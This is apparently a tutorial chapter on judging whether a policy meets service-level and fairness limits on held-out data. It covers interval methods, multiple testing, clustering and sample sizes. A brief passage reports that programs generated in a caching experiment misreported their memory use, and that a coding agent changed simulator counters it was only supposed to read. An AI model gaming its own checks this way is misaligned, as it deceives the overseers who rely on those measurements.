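Two people can measure the service level of the same policy and get different answers because they use different definitions. Tan, Paul and colleagues, in *Mitigating Inventory Overstocking*, distinguish several measures that contracts use:

- The cycle service level, or Type 1 service level, is the share of restocking cycles in which the shop never runs out.
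- The fill rate, or Type 2 service level, is the share of demand that the shop serves immediately from stock.
- A further measure also takes into account how long customers wait for goods that were out of stock.

The delivery firm measures the share of demand served within a time limit. Suppose a shop restocks weekly, and customers ask for 100 items in each of ten weeks. It runs 40 items short in one week but delivers 25 of them within the three days it promises. Its cycle service level is 90%, its fill rate is 96%, and it serves 98.5% of demand within the promised time. A shop that validates its policy on the fill rate and tests it on the cycle service level would see a drop of six points even if the policy and the customers stayed the same.

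### Why a short period shows a higher fill rate

Even with a single definition, the length of the measuring period affects the result. Suppose a shop starts every week with 100 items, and weekly demand is either 50 or 150 with equal probability. In the long run, it serves 75 of every 100 items requested, a fill rate of 75%. Over a single week, the fill rate is either 100% or 66.7%, with an average of 83.3%. Over two weeks, the average is 79.2%.

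The short-period average is higher because it gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one, although the busy week has three times as many customers and all the shortages. Tan and colleagues attribute the general result to Chen, Lin and Thomas (2003), who proved it for shops that receive new stock without delay. Banerjee and Paul (2005) then showed that the expected fill rate falls as the number of periods grows. Tan and colleagues extended the result to shops that wait for new stock.

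In one example, the standard formula for a 90% fill rate gives an average of 92.73% over 15 periods. The shop could hold 4% less stock and still average 90% over the contract period. The difference is especially large when the shop begins with full shelves, because the early periods then have few shortages.

A firm that validates a policy over two weeks and tests it over a year could therefore see a fall of nearly three points that the policy did not cause. If it validates over a year and tests over two weeks, the same effect can hide a real failure. A short period also makes the result more variable. *Measuring item fill-rate performance in a finite horizon* (2005) treats the fill rate over a fixed period as a random variable, because a supplier may have to pay a penalty if the fill rate for that period is too low. In *Finite time horizon fill rate analysis for multiple customer cases*,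 Abbasi, Hosseinifard and colleagues study the same problem for a supplier with several customers.

The delivery firm faces this problem if it averages daily percentages instead of pooling all orders. Both evaluations should pool orders the same way, cover periods of the same length and start with similar backlogs.

### Limits checked against the policy's own figures

A measurement can also be wrong because the policy produces the figures that the check uses. In the caching experiment in *Vulcan*, described earlier, generated programs reported 16 bytes of records per stored object but used up to 40. In a related experiment with a coding agent, four of ten programs changed internal counters in the cache simulator that they were only supposed to read.

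A delivery policy that set its own promised delivery times could have a similar advantage, because it could raise its service level by promising later deliveries. The firm can prevent this by measuring lateness against promised times that the policy cannot change, using records that the policy cannot write to.

### What to record for each region

Once the measurements agree, the firm can compare regions. For each one it needs the sample sizes, the slack on validation data, the test value with an interval, and the constraint gap. Suppose the firm also starts serving an island with only 60 orders in each sample. The table shows invented results for the island and three other regions.

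| Region | Orders per sample | Validation service level | Slack, in points | Test service level | 95% interval for the test | Constraint gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 400 | 95.25% | 0.25 | 96.0% | 93.6–97.5% | −0.75 |
| Coast | 400 | 95.5% | 0.5 | 94.5% | 91.8–96.3% | +1.0 |
| Mountains | 400 | 95.25% | 0.25 | 90.5% | 87.2–93.0% | +4.75 |
| Island | 60 | 95.0% | 0 | 90.0% | 79.9–95.3% | +5.0 |

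The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the simple standard error. Based on these intervals, the coast and the island could still have a true service level of 95%, even though both measured below that limit, but the mountains probably could not.

The test interval is a better guide than the gap to whether a region fails, though the gap helps to explain why. The gap is slightly larger on the island than in the mountains, but its standard error is 4.8 points on the island and only 1.8 in the mountains. The gap also includes noise from the validation sample and any selection effect.

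*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts tend to leave small groups out of such tables or merge them into a category such as "other", which may combine groups that have little in common. If the firm merged the island with the coast, the table would show a combined service level of 93.9% but not where the late orders were.

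### Patterns that suggest a real failure

Repeating the measurement in new periods separates a real failure from noise better than studying one table more closely. A region with a true service level of exactly 95% still measures below 95% in about 44% of samples of 400 orders. The chance that this happens four months in a row is about 4%. With eight such regions, the chance that at least one measures below 95% four months in a row is about 26%, and for six months in a row it is about 6%. If the firm names one suspect region in advance, the 4% figure applies to a four-month run.

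A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of a neural network. If the firm repeats the training with ten different seeds and every policy fails in the mountains, the result doesn't depend on one unlucky training run. But if the firm tested all ten policies on the same 400 orders, that sample may have been unlucky, so the firm needs new orders as well as new seeds.

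If most of a region's late orders came from one van on one day, bad luck is a likely explanation. If they occur on many days and mostly on long routes, a weakness in the policy is more likely. A persistent failure can also come from a change in the mix of customers, as described earlier. Failures caused by noise tend to move from region to region and to shrink as the samples grow.

### A failure on Adult and a false alarm on COMPAS

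Published experiments show how hard it is to draw conclusions from a single split of the data. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* trained linear classifiers on Adult, the income dataset, and constrained their recall, the share of actual high earners they identified. Recall in each of four overlapping groups (Black people, white people, women and men) had to be at least 95% of the overall recall. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, the paper trained neural networks under the constraint described earlier, which allowed each group's rate of positive predictions among actual reoffenders to exceed the overall rate by at most five percentage points.

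The table gives the worst constraint value over the four groups, in percentage points. The main method, described earlier, adjusts the fines according to real counts. One alternative uses smooth substitutes for the counts throughout, and the other adjusts the fines by a simpler rule.

| Dataset | Method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraint | +8.0 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
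| Adult | Smooth substitutes | 0 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Adult | Main method | +1.8 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| Adult | Simpler rule | 0 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| COMPAS | No constraint | +11.5 | +21.4 | +10.8 |
| COMPAS | Smooth substitutes | 0 | +4.0 | +2.8 |
| COMPAS | Main method | 0.0 | +8.5 | +1.1 |
| COMPAS | Simpler rule | 0 | +8.1 | +1.5 |

On Adult, the main method's violation was 0.0176 in training, 0.0023 in validation and 0.0559 in test. It nearly met the limit on validation data, but its violation on test data was no lower than an unconstrained classifier's. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* attributes this partly to the small number of Black high earners: 345 in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data.

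With only 42 people, one person changes the measured recall by 2.4 points. Suppose the classifier's true recall in this group is 60%. The standard error is then 7.6 points on the validation data and 3.7 on the test data, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{7.6^2 + 3.7^2} \approx 8.4 \text{ points}.$$

No group exceeded 0.2 on the validation data, so if this group was the worst on the test data, its constraint value rose by at least 5.4 points. Noise alone would produce a rise at least that large about a quarter of the time, and still more than a fifth of the time if the true recall were 80%. The reported figure is also a maximum over four groups, so noise in any one of them can raise it.

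Sampling error could therefore explain the whole change between validation and test, but the policy probably breaks its limit. It exceeded the limit by 1.8 points in training, while the other two constrained policies met it exactly. Those two also stayed within 0.6 points of the limit on the same test data, so the test sample was not difficult for every policy. The true violation may well be smaller than 5.6 points, and 42 people were too few to confirm it.

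On COMPAS, the main method did worse on validation data than on test data, with a violation of 0.0004 in training, 0.0851 in validation and 0.0111 in test. A selection effect would have done the opposite and made the validation result look too good. All four policies did worse on validation data than on test data, even the one trained without a constraint, which suggests that the 612 validation cases were an unusual sample. A developer who relied on validation results alone would have accepted the Adult policy and rejected the COMPAS one, although the COMPAS policy came much closer to its limit on the test data.

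Larger groups reduce such swings but may not remove them. In another task from the paper, a new classifier had to keep at least 95% of an older classifier's correct decisions in each of ten regions. There were 183,000 validation cases and 366,000 test cases. The main method's largest violation was 0 in training, 0.7 percentage points in validation and 1.3 in test. How much of that is noise would depend on the size of the regions.

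### Why the worst region looks worse than it is

The worst measured value is biased even if every region's own measurement is right on average. Suppose all eight regions have a true service level of exactly 95% and the firm measures each on 400 orders. On average, the worst of them will show a shortfall of roughly 1.5 points, because the firm picks out the region with the most bad luck. The chance that at least one region measures below 95% is 99%. For measured constraint values Ĝ<sub>k</sub> that are right on average,

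$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat G_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k G_k.$$

The bias grows if the firm divides the same data more finely. If it split the 3,200 orders equally among 32 districts, all truly at 95%, the lowest measured rate would on average be about five points below 95%. The bias nearly disappears if one region is much worse than the rest, because that region will then almost always have the lowest measured rate.

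A firm that sends more vans to its worst region each month may overestimate their effect. Part of the region's poor result was bad luck, so its measured service level would probably have improved anyway. For this reason, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) uses simulated clinical trials to assess estimates separately for the group that truly benefits least from a treatment and for the group that each method predicts will benefit least.

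Measures of how much groups differ have a similar bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all of the common measures they examined, such as the difference between the best and worst groups, overstate the true differences on average. For the variance between K groups, with standard errors σ<sub>k</sub>, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

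Even if all the firm's regions are equally good, their measured service levels will typically have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The firm can therefore subtract the average squared standard error, about 1.2, from the measured variance. If the measured standard deviation is 2 points, the corrected variance is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, which corresponds to true differences with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

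The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds another round of sampling noise rather than correcting this bias. In a simulation with 100 groups whose true performance was equal, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both rounds of noise, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

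They also trained a classifier on Adult and compared its recall across race and age groups, some of them very small. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall, but the corrected ones included zero. The data therefore could not establish a difference, though the classifier may still have treated the groups unequally.

### Group size and overfitting to fairness limits

A small group makes a limit harder to measure and also easier to overfit. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* bounds the average amount by which the difference between two groups' predictions grows from training to new data. Using the whole training set of n cases, the bound is

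$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^{2}\right] I(W;V)}.$$

The two groups have n₀ and n₁ cases, and I(W; V) measures how much information the model contains about the training cases and their group membership. For 1,000 cases split equally between the groups, the sum of the two fractions is about 0.004. If one group has only 50 of the 1,000 cases, the sum is about 0.02, so the bound is about five times as high for the same I(W; V).

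Equalized odds is a stricter requirement that compares the groups separately among positive and negative cases. The bound depends on the smallest of these four subgroups, so even a group with thousands of members can have a loose bound if few of them are positive cases, as with the high earners in the Adult dataset.

On COMPAS, the difference between men's and women's predictions grew noticeably from training to test data, especially when there were few training cases. This happened with ordinary training and with three methods designed to reduce the difference. In some cases, a method designed for fairness doubled the growth.

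The paper then tested a simple remedy, taking half of every training batch from each group. The table shows the remaining difference between men and women on test data, in percentage points.

| Fairness method | Ordinary batches, 250 cases | Balanced batches, 250 cases | Ordinary batches, 2,500 cases | Balanced batches, 2,500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
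| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

With 2,500 cases, balancing helped DiffDP and HSIC greatly but had little effect on Prejudice Remover. These figures show the difference on test data, not how much it grew since training, so they do not directly measure overfitting. With HSIC and ordinary batches, ten times as much data hardly reduced the difference. Overfitting should shrink with more data, so balancing probably helped HSIC mainly by making training more effective. Balancing adds no new cases from the smaller group, so it cannot make that group's service level easier to measure.

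### Partial pooling and the small group it can hide

For groups that are too small to measure well, statisticians often use partial pooling, also called shrinkage. It moves each group's measured value towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. In its simplest form, the estimate for region k is

$$\tilde s_k = w_k\,\hat s_k + (1-w_k)\,\bar s, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2},$$

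where ŝ<sub>k</sub> is the region's measured service level, s̄ the overall average and σ<sub>k</sub> the region's standard error. The standard deviation τ describes how much the true service levels differ between regions. If they hardly differ, the estimates move almost all the way to the average.

Using information from related groups makes the estimates more precise and reduces the bias in the worst region's value. In *Model-based metrics* (2021), such estimates often had much narrower intervals for small groups and were often more accurate. The method in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases.

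Partial pooling can make a bad small group look acceptable. The island's measured service level was 90% on 60 test orders, with a standard error of 3.9 points. If the overall average is 95.5% and the regions' true service levels have a standard deviation of one point, the island's own result gets a weight of 6%. Its pooled estimate is then 95.2%, which meets the limit. If its true service level is 90%, this estimate is about five points too high.

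The result depends heavily on τ. With a standard deviation of three points instead of one, the pooled estimate is 93.4%, which does not meet the limit. The firm has to estimate τ from only nine regions, and most of those may resemble each other while the island differs.

In simulated clinical trials from *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), separate estimates for each group had almost no bias but the largest average error. Pooled estimates were more biased for groups that differed from the rest, although three of the pooling methods had 35% to 47% less bias for those groups than the overall average did. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should judge a pooled estimate by its total error, which combines bias and variance.

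However, a low total error across all regions is not enough when every region must meet a minimum service level, because slightly better estimates for eight ordinary regions can offset a very bad one for the island. The firm can use pooled estimates to predict next month's service levels, but it should show each region's own result and interval beside them. *Model-based metrics* also cautions that no method replaces better data. If the firm had measured 90% for the island on 400 orders instead of 60, the pooled estimate would have been 93.8% even with a τ of one point, and the firm could have seen the failure.

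## Designing a held-out evaluation that tells real failure from noise

With enough orders, the firm can establish that a region is below its limit, but not whether the cause is a lucky validation result or a change in conditions, such as winter roads. To tell which, it needs a fresh sample set aside before development begins.

### A procedure with three samples

1. Write down the limits, the regions, the definition of a late order, the sampling periods and the rules for reaching a verdict.
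2. Choose days for the fresh sample at random from the same period as the validation data, and reserve a later period for the test.
3. Develop the policy on the training and validation data only.
4. Freeze the policy, including every threshold and the software around it.
5. Measure the frozen policy on all three samples with the same code.
6. Calculate the intervals, split the constraint gap into two parts and apply the rules from step 1.

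Evaluators have to set the rules before they see the results, because afterwards they can find a definition of lateness, or a grouping of regions, under which the policy passes. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, likewise asks evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. If they adjust the procedure later, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

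For a dispatching policy, step 5 means running it in a simulator or on the road, because records of another dispatcher's decisions may not show what would have happened under this policy.

### Splitting the constraint gap

With Ĝ for a measured constraint value, the gap splits as follows:

$$\hat G_{\text{test}}-\hat G_{\text{val}}=\underbrace{(\hat G_{\text{fresh}}-\hat G_{\text{val}})}_{\text{estimates the selection effect}}+\underbrace{(\hat G_{\text{test}}-\hat G_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{estimates the effect of the shift}}$$

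Suppose that in the mountains 4.75% of orders are late on the validation data, 5.0% on the fresh sample and 8.5% on the test data. The gap of 3.75 percentage points between validation and test is then 0.25 points of selection effect and 3.5 points of shift.

Each part has its own standard error. For two independent samples with late shares p₁ and p₂, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

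With 400 validation orders and 2,000 orders in each of the other samples, the standard error in the mountains is 1.2 points for the selection effect and 0.8 for the shift. Most of the selection effect's error comes from the small validation sample, and even unlimited fresh orders would only reduce it to about 1.1 points. A firm that wants to measure its selection effect therefore needs a large validation sample from the start.

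The estimates of the selection effect and the shift both use the fresh sample, so their errors are linked. If that sample happens to contain too many late orders, the selection effect looks too large and the shift looks too small by the same amount.

The first part measures selection only if the validation and fresh samples come from the same conditions. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify tests the quality of each experiment as well as its outcome, for instance by checking that each group received its intended share of users. The firm could similarly check that both samples have about the same number of orders per day and the same mix of addresses.

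### The ImageNet replication and later studies

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the gap in a similar way for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (the selection effect), a distribution gap (the shift) and the new test set's sampling error, which was at most about one point on ImageNet.

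The new images came from a separate collection effort, so they were not a truly fresh sample. For any single model, the effect of tuning on the old test images could not be separated from the effect of differences between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Later models would have gained little on the new images if years of tuning had produced only apparent progress. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mainly from the new images being slightly harder. They conceded that tuning might account for an equal part of every model's drop, which only a truly fresh sample would reveal.

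Matching the conditions was difficult. Average accuracy on the new ImageNet test set varied by 14 points depending on how many human raters had to agree on an image's label before it was included. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had introduced a statistical bias. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The firm can avoid this problem by drawing a fresh sample at random in advance.

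Later work also suggests that selection effects are often small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among 30 hyperparameter settings by validation accuracy with choosing by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, but in the main results the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 model-dataset combinations. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same setting in almost half of the runs.

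These results are only partly reassuring for the delivery firm, because even a small selection effect matters when a policy has no slack. Fregonara and colleagues also tried at most 100 randomly chosen settings per run, far fewer than an automated search can cover.

### Two control policies

A drop in service level between the fresh and test samples shows that the policy did worse under the new conditions, but not whether any other policy would have done better. To check that, the firm can run the same samples through a baseline, such as a fixed timetable that nobody has tuned on these data. If the baseline's service level also falls, the region has become harder to serve. If only the learned policy declines, it probably relied on something that changed.

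The two drops are not directly comparable if the policies start at different levels. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each case has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and a normal distribution converts the difference between them into a success rate. In this model, the same increase in difficulty can take one policy from 95% to 91.5%, a drop of 3.5 points, and another from 97% to 94.6%, a drop of 2.4 points. The researchers present the model only as an illustration, but it is a reason not to blame the learned policy for every extra point it loses.

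The second control is the same learner trained to a stricter limit, say 97% instead of 95%. If this version meets the 95% limit on the fresh and test samples, the original failed because it had too little slack. If it fails too, either the shift is too large for two points of extra slack, or the learner does not achieve the level it trains for. The firm should develop the control with as many trials on the validation data as the original, so that both have the same chance of a lucky result.

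### Exact intervals for late orders

For independent orders, the binomial distribution gives an interval that does not rely on a normal approximation. If k of n orders are late, the upper bound p<sub>U</sub> and the lower bound p<sub>L</sub> for the true late share satisfy

$$P(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.05,\qquad P(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.05,$$

where X is the number of late orders in a sample of n. A true share above p<sub>U</sub> would produce so few late orders less than 5% of the time, and a share below p<sub>L</sub> would produce so many less than 5% of the time. Each bound holds with at least 95% confidence, and together they form the exact 90% interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With 98 late orders out of 2,000, it runs from 4.1% to 5.8%, which corresponds to a service level between 94.2% and 95.9%.

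Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's formula because exact intervals are wider than necessary. The extra width is useful in a test that decides whether to accept a policy, because it keeps the chance of a wrong claim at or below 5%.

### How clustering shrinks a sample

Orders that share a van provide less information than separate ones. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

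$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here m is the number of orders per van trip, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two orders on the same trip. The table shows the effective sample size of 400 orders if ρ is 0.05.

| How the firm draws 400 orders | Design effect | Effective number of orders | Standard error at a 95% service level |
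|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order from each of 400 trips | 1.00 | 400 | 1.1 points |
| 4 orders from each of 100 trips | 1.15 | 348 | 1.2 points |
| 40 orders from each of 10 trips | 2.95 | 136 | 1.9 points |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such calculations predict the precision of language-model evaluations. Among school mathematics problems built from the same template, ρ was 0.74. Scores on 100 problems varied by 2.7 points from sample to sample when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In a programming benchmark, ρ was only about 0.04 among tasks from the same code repository, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much precision as about 26 randomly chosen tasks.

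The simple formula underestimated the increase for the mathematics problems by 13% to 21% because it didn't account for sampling without replacement from a small pool. Predictions that accounted for this were within a few percent of the measured values.

If the firm doesn't know ρ, it can resample whole clusters:

1. Draw as many days as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the orders of each drawn day.
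2. Calculate the service level on these orders.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval.

The cluster should be the largest unit whose cases are affected by the same chance events. For the firm this is the day, because a storm delays many vans at once. In other applications it may be a customer who orders repeatedly, or an episode in which a robot makes hundreds of linked decisions. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times in each condition and resampled whole tasks. Intervals computed as if the attempts were independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower.

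Resampling works badly with few clusters. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, mentions a common minimum of about 50 clusters, so the firm should spread each sample over two months rather than one. The firm can also estimate the design effect from earlier data and multiply the width of the simple interval by its square root. In Qiu's tests, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the plain success rate.

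Clusters also matter when the firm divides its data. At first, Qiu split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level into a small part for making the predictions and a larger part for checking them. Most of the original questions behind the small part also appeared in the larger one, in different versions. If the firm split single orders at random, the same van trip could appear in both the validation and the fresh sample, and the policy's luck on that trip would affect both results. Splitting by whole days keeps each trip in one sample.

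### Training seeds and test orders

A frozen policy has one true service level in each region, and the measurement is uncertain only because orders are sampled. A claim about the training method has a second source of uncertainty, because training with another random seed would have produced a different policy.

Suppose the firm trains ten policies with different seeds, and their true service levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. It tests all of them on the same 2,000 orders from one region. The seeds contribute 0.6/√10, or about 0.2 points, to the standard error of the average service level. The orders still contribute about 0.5 points if the same orders tend to be late under every policy, so the combined standard error is about 0.5 points. Treating the results as 20,000 independent orders would give 0.15 points.

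*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, similarly separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs on the same questions reduce the variation within each question but do not show how the model would do on other questions. Likewise, the firm can simulate the same orders a hundred times without learning anything about next month's.

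### Three verdicts and the number of tests

A test with only two outcomes forces the firm to treat weak evidence as a pass or as a failure. Three verdicts avoid this:

- **Met:** the whole 90% interval for the service level is at or above 95%.
- **Violated:** the region's service level is significantly below 95%, after a correction for testing several regions.
- **Undetermined:** the data support neither claim.

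The policy as a whole meets its limits if every region does, and violates them if any region does. The Adult classifier described earlier had only 42 people in its smallest validation group, so its result on the validation data would have been undetermined.

Only one of the two claims needs the correction. The firm can claim without it that the policy meets all eight limits, provided it shows this separately in every region, with at most a 5% chance of error in each test. If the mountains are truly below 95%, the firm can wrongly accept the policy only if the mountain test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the policy to pass the other seven tests as well cannot raise that chance. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) attributes this intersection-union principle to Berger and to Berger and Hsu, and warns that it can have low power, meaning a low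 chance of detecting something that is true.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that overall power falls quickly as a policy has to pass more tests. If a policy meets eight limits and each independent test has an 80% chance of confirming that it meets one of them, the chance that all eight tests succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. To keep the overall power at 80% or above, each test needs a power of 97.5%, because the permitted 20% risk of a miss is divided among the eight tests.

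A claim that some region fails needs the opposite treatment. If all eight regions are truly at exactly 95% and the firm tests each at the 5% level, it will wrongly accuse at least one region about a third of the time. Holm's method prevents this. It uses each region's p-value, which here is the probability of at least as many late orders if the region's true level were 95%:

1. Order the regions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
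2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the regions before it count as violated.

The correction for multiple testing must cover every comparison the firm makes, not just those it reports. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to reanalyse the published scores of nine language models on 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

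The firm needs no correction if it suspects a region in advance and makes a claim only about that region, as *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) explains. Results for overlapping groups, such as women and Black people in the Adult data, are correlated. Holm's method still controls the error rate for such groups but may be stricter than necessary. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) instead uses the Romano–Wolf method, which resamples whole patients so that the correction reflects how much the groups overlap.

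### How many orders the firm needs

To detect a true late share p₁ when the limit is p₀, the usual approximation is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% one-sided error and 80% power. For a region with 7% late orders and a limit of 5%, n is about 820. Detecting the same change between two samples takes more orders, because both have sampling error:

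$$n\text{ in each sample}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}\approx 1{,}740.$$

| Aim, at 5% one-sided error and 80% power | True service level | Independent orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that one region is below 95% | 93% | 820 |
| Detect that one region is below 95% | 94% | 3,120 |
| Detect a drop between two samples | 95%, then 93% | 1,740 in each |
| Show that one region meets 95% | 97% | 630 |
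| Show that one region meets 95% | 96% | 2,740 |
| Show that all eight regions meet 95% | 97% in each | 1,200 per region |
| Show that all eight regions meet 95% | 96% in each | 5,500 per region |

An exact test needs slightly more orders, up to about 900 in the first row. These numbers assume independent orders, so a design effect of two doubles all of them. With only 400 test orders per region, the firm would detect a true level of 93% about half the time.

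If a region's true rate is exactly 95%, the test has at most a 5% chance of confirming that the region meets its limit, however many orders the firm collects. Optimisation tends to leave policies close to the limit, so the test will often not determine whether a cost-minimising policy meets it.

### The eight regions from table to verdict

Suppose the firm measures its frozen policy on 400 validation orders, 2,000 fresh orders and 2,000 test orders in each region. The results below are invented. The last two columns give the change in the late share, so a positive number means service got worse.

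| Region | Validation | Fresh | Test | Fresh minus validation, in points | Test minus fresh, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Suburbs | 95.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Port | 95.25% | 94.6% | 94.9% | +0.65 | −0.3 |
| Valley | 95.75% | 95.1% | 95.3% | +0.65 | −0.2 |
| Plain | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.5% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Coast | 95.5% | 95.2% | 94.4% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
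| Forest | 96.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Mountains | 95.25% | 95.0% | 91.5% | +0.25 | +3.5 |

Every region passes on the validation data, but four are below 95% on the test data. The next table gives the exact intervals for the test data and the p-values for a violation.

| Region | 90% interval for the test service level | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 96.5–97.8% | 1.00 | Met |
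| Suburbs | 94.2–95.9% | 0.60 | Undetermined |
| Port | 94.0–95.7% | 0.43 | Undetermined |
| Valley | 94.4–96.1% | 0.74 | Undetermined |
| Plain | 94.7–96.2% | 0.86 | Undetermined |
| Coast | 93.5–95.2% | 0.12 | Undetermined |
| Forest | 92.9–94.8% | 0.016 | Undetermined |
| Mountains | 90.4–92.5% | below 0.001 | Violated |

The mountains have the smallest p-value, far below the first threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.006. The forest has the next smallest, 0.016, which is above the second threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.007, so Holm's method stops there. The policy as a whole violates its limits because of the mountains.

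The drop in the mountains came almost entirely between the fresh and test samples. It is more than four times its standard error of 0.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the fixed timetable fell from 97.0% to 94.6% there and changed by less than a point elsewhere. Under the model of Recht and colleagues, difficulty increased by the same amount for both policies. The mountains became harder to serve, and nothing suggests that the learned policy is especially fragile.

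In the forest, the service level was 94.1% on the fresh sample, so any failure there began before the new conditions. The validation result was 1.9 points better than the fresh one, with a standard error of 1.1 points. This is weak evidence of a selection effect there, because the forest is the most extreme of eight regions. The average estimated selection effect across all eight regions is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.4 points. That is compatible with no effect or with one of more than a point.

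To check whether the policy breaks the constraint in the forest, the firm can name that region in advance and test the frozen policy on new orders from it, this time at the full 5% significance level. If the true service level there is 94%, the firm needs about 3,120 new orders.

Testing the stricter version of the policy, trained to 97%, helps to choose a remedy. Suppose it reaches 96.1% on the test data in the forest, which is enough for the verdict "met", but only 94.4% in the mountains. More slack would then probably solve the problem in the forest, but the policy might still miss the limit in the mountains in winter.

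Comparing verdicts can also mislead. Without Holm's correction, the forest would count as violated and the coast as undetermined, yet their test results differ by only 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* notes that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another is not itself evidence that the groups differ. The firm has to test the difference directly before claiming that there is one.

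All these intervals assume that orders are independent. If resampling by day gave a design effect of two, the conclusions for the city and the mountains would not change, but the forest would no longer be significantly below 95%, even without the correction.

### Splits by time or site

Testing on a later period measures the combined effect of everything that changed, including the weather, the customers and the traffic. To isolate one factor, the firm can split its existing data by that factor. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for models that predict how road users move. It calculates a chosen characteristic of each recorded scenario, trains and validates models on one part of the range, and tests them on the rest. The format and quality of the data stay the same, so only the chosen characteristic shifts.

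For example, the firm could rank all days by the number of orders, exclude the busiest fifth from training and validation, and use them as test data. If busy days also tend to be rainy, the result will reflect both order volume and rain. The share of late orders on these days also doesn't predict the annual average, because the firm deliberately chose unusual days.

To find out whether the policy will work in a new town, the firm has to hold out whole towns. The sample size is then the number of towns, not the number of orders. If the firm holds out only one town, it learns about that town but can't estimate how much towns differ, even if the town has many orders.

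### Repeated looks at the results

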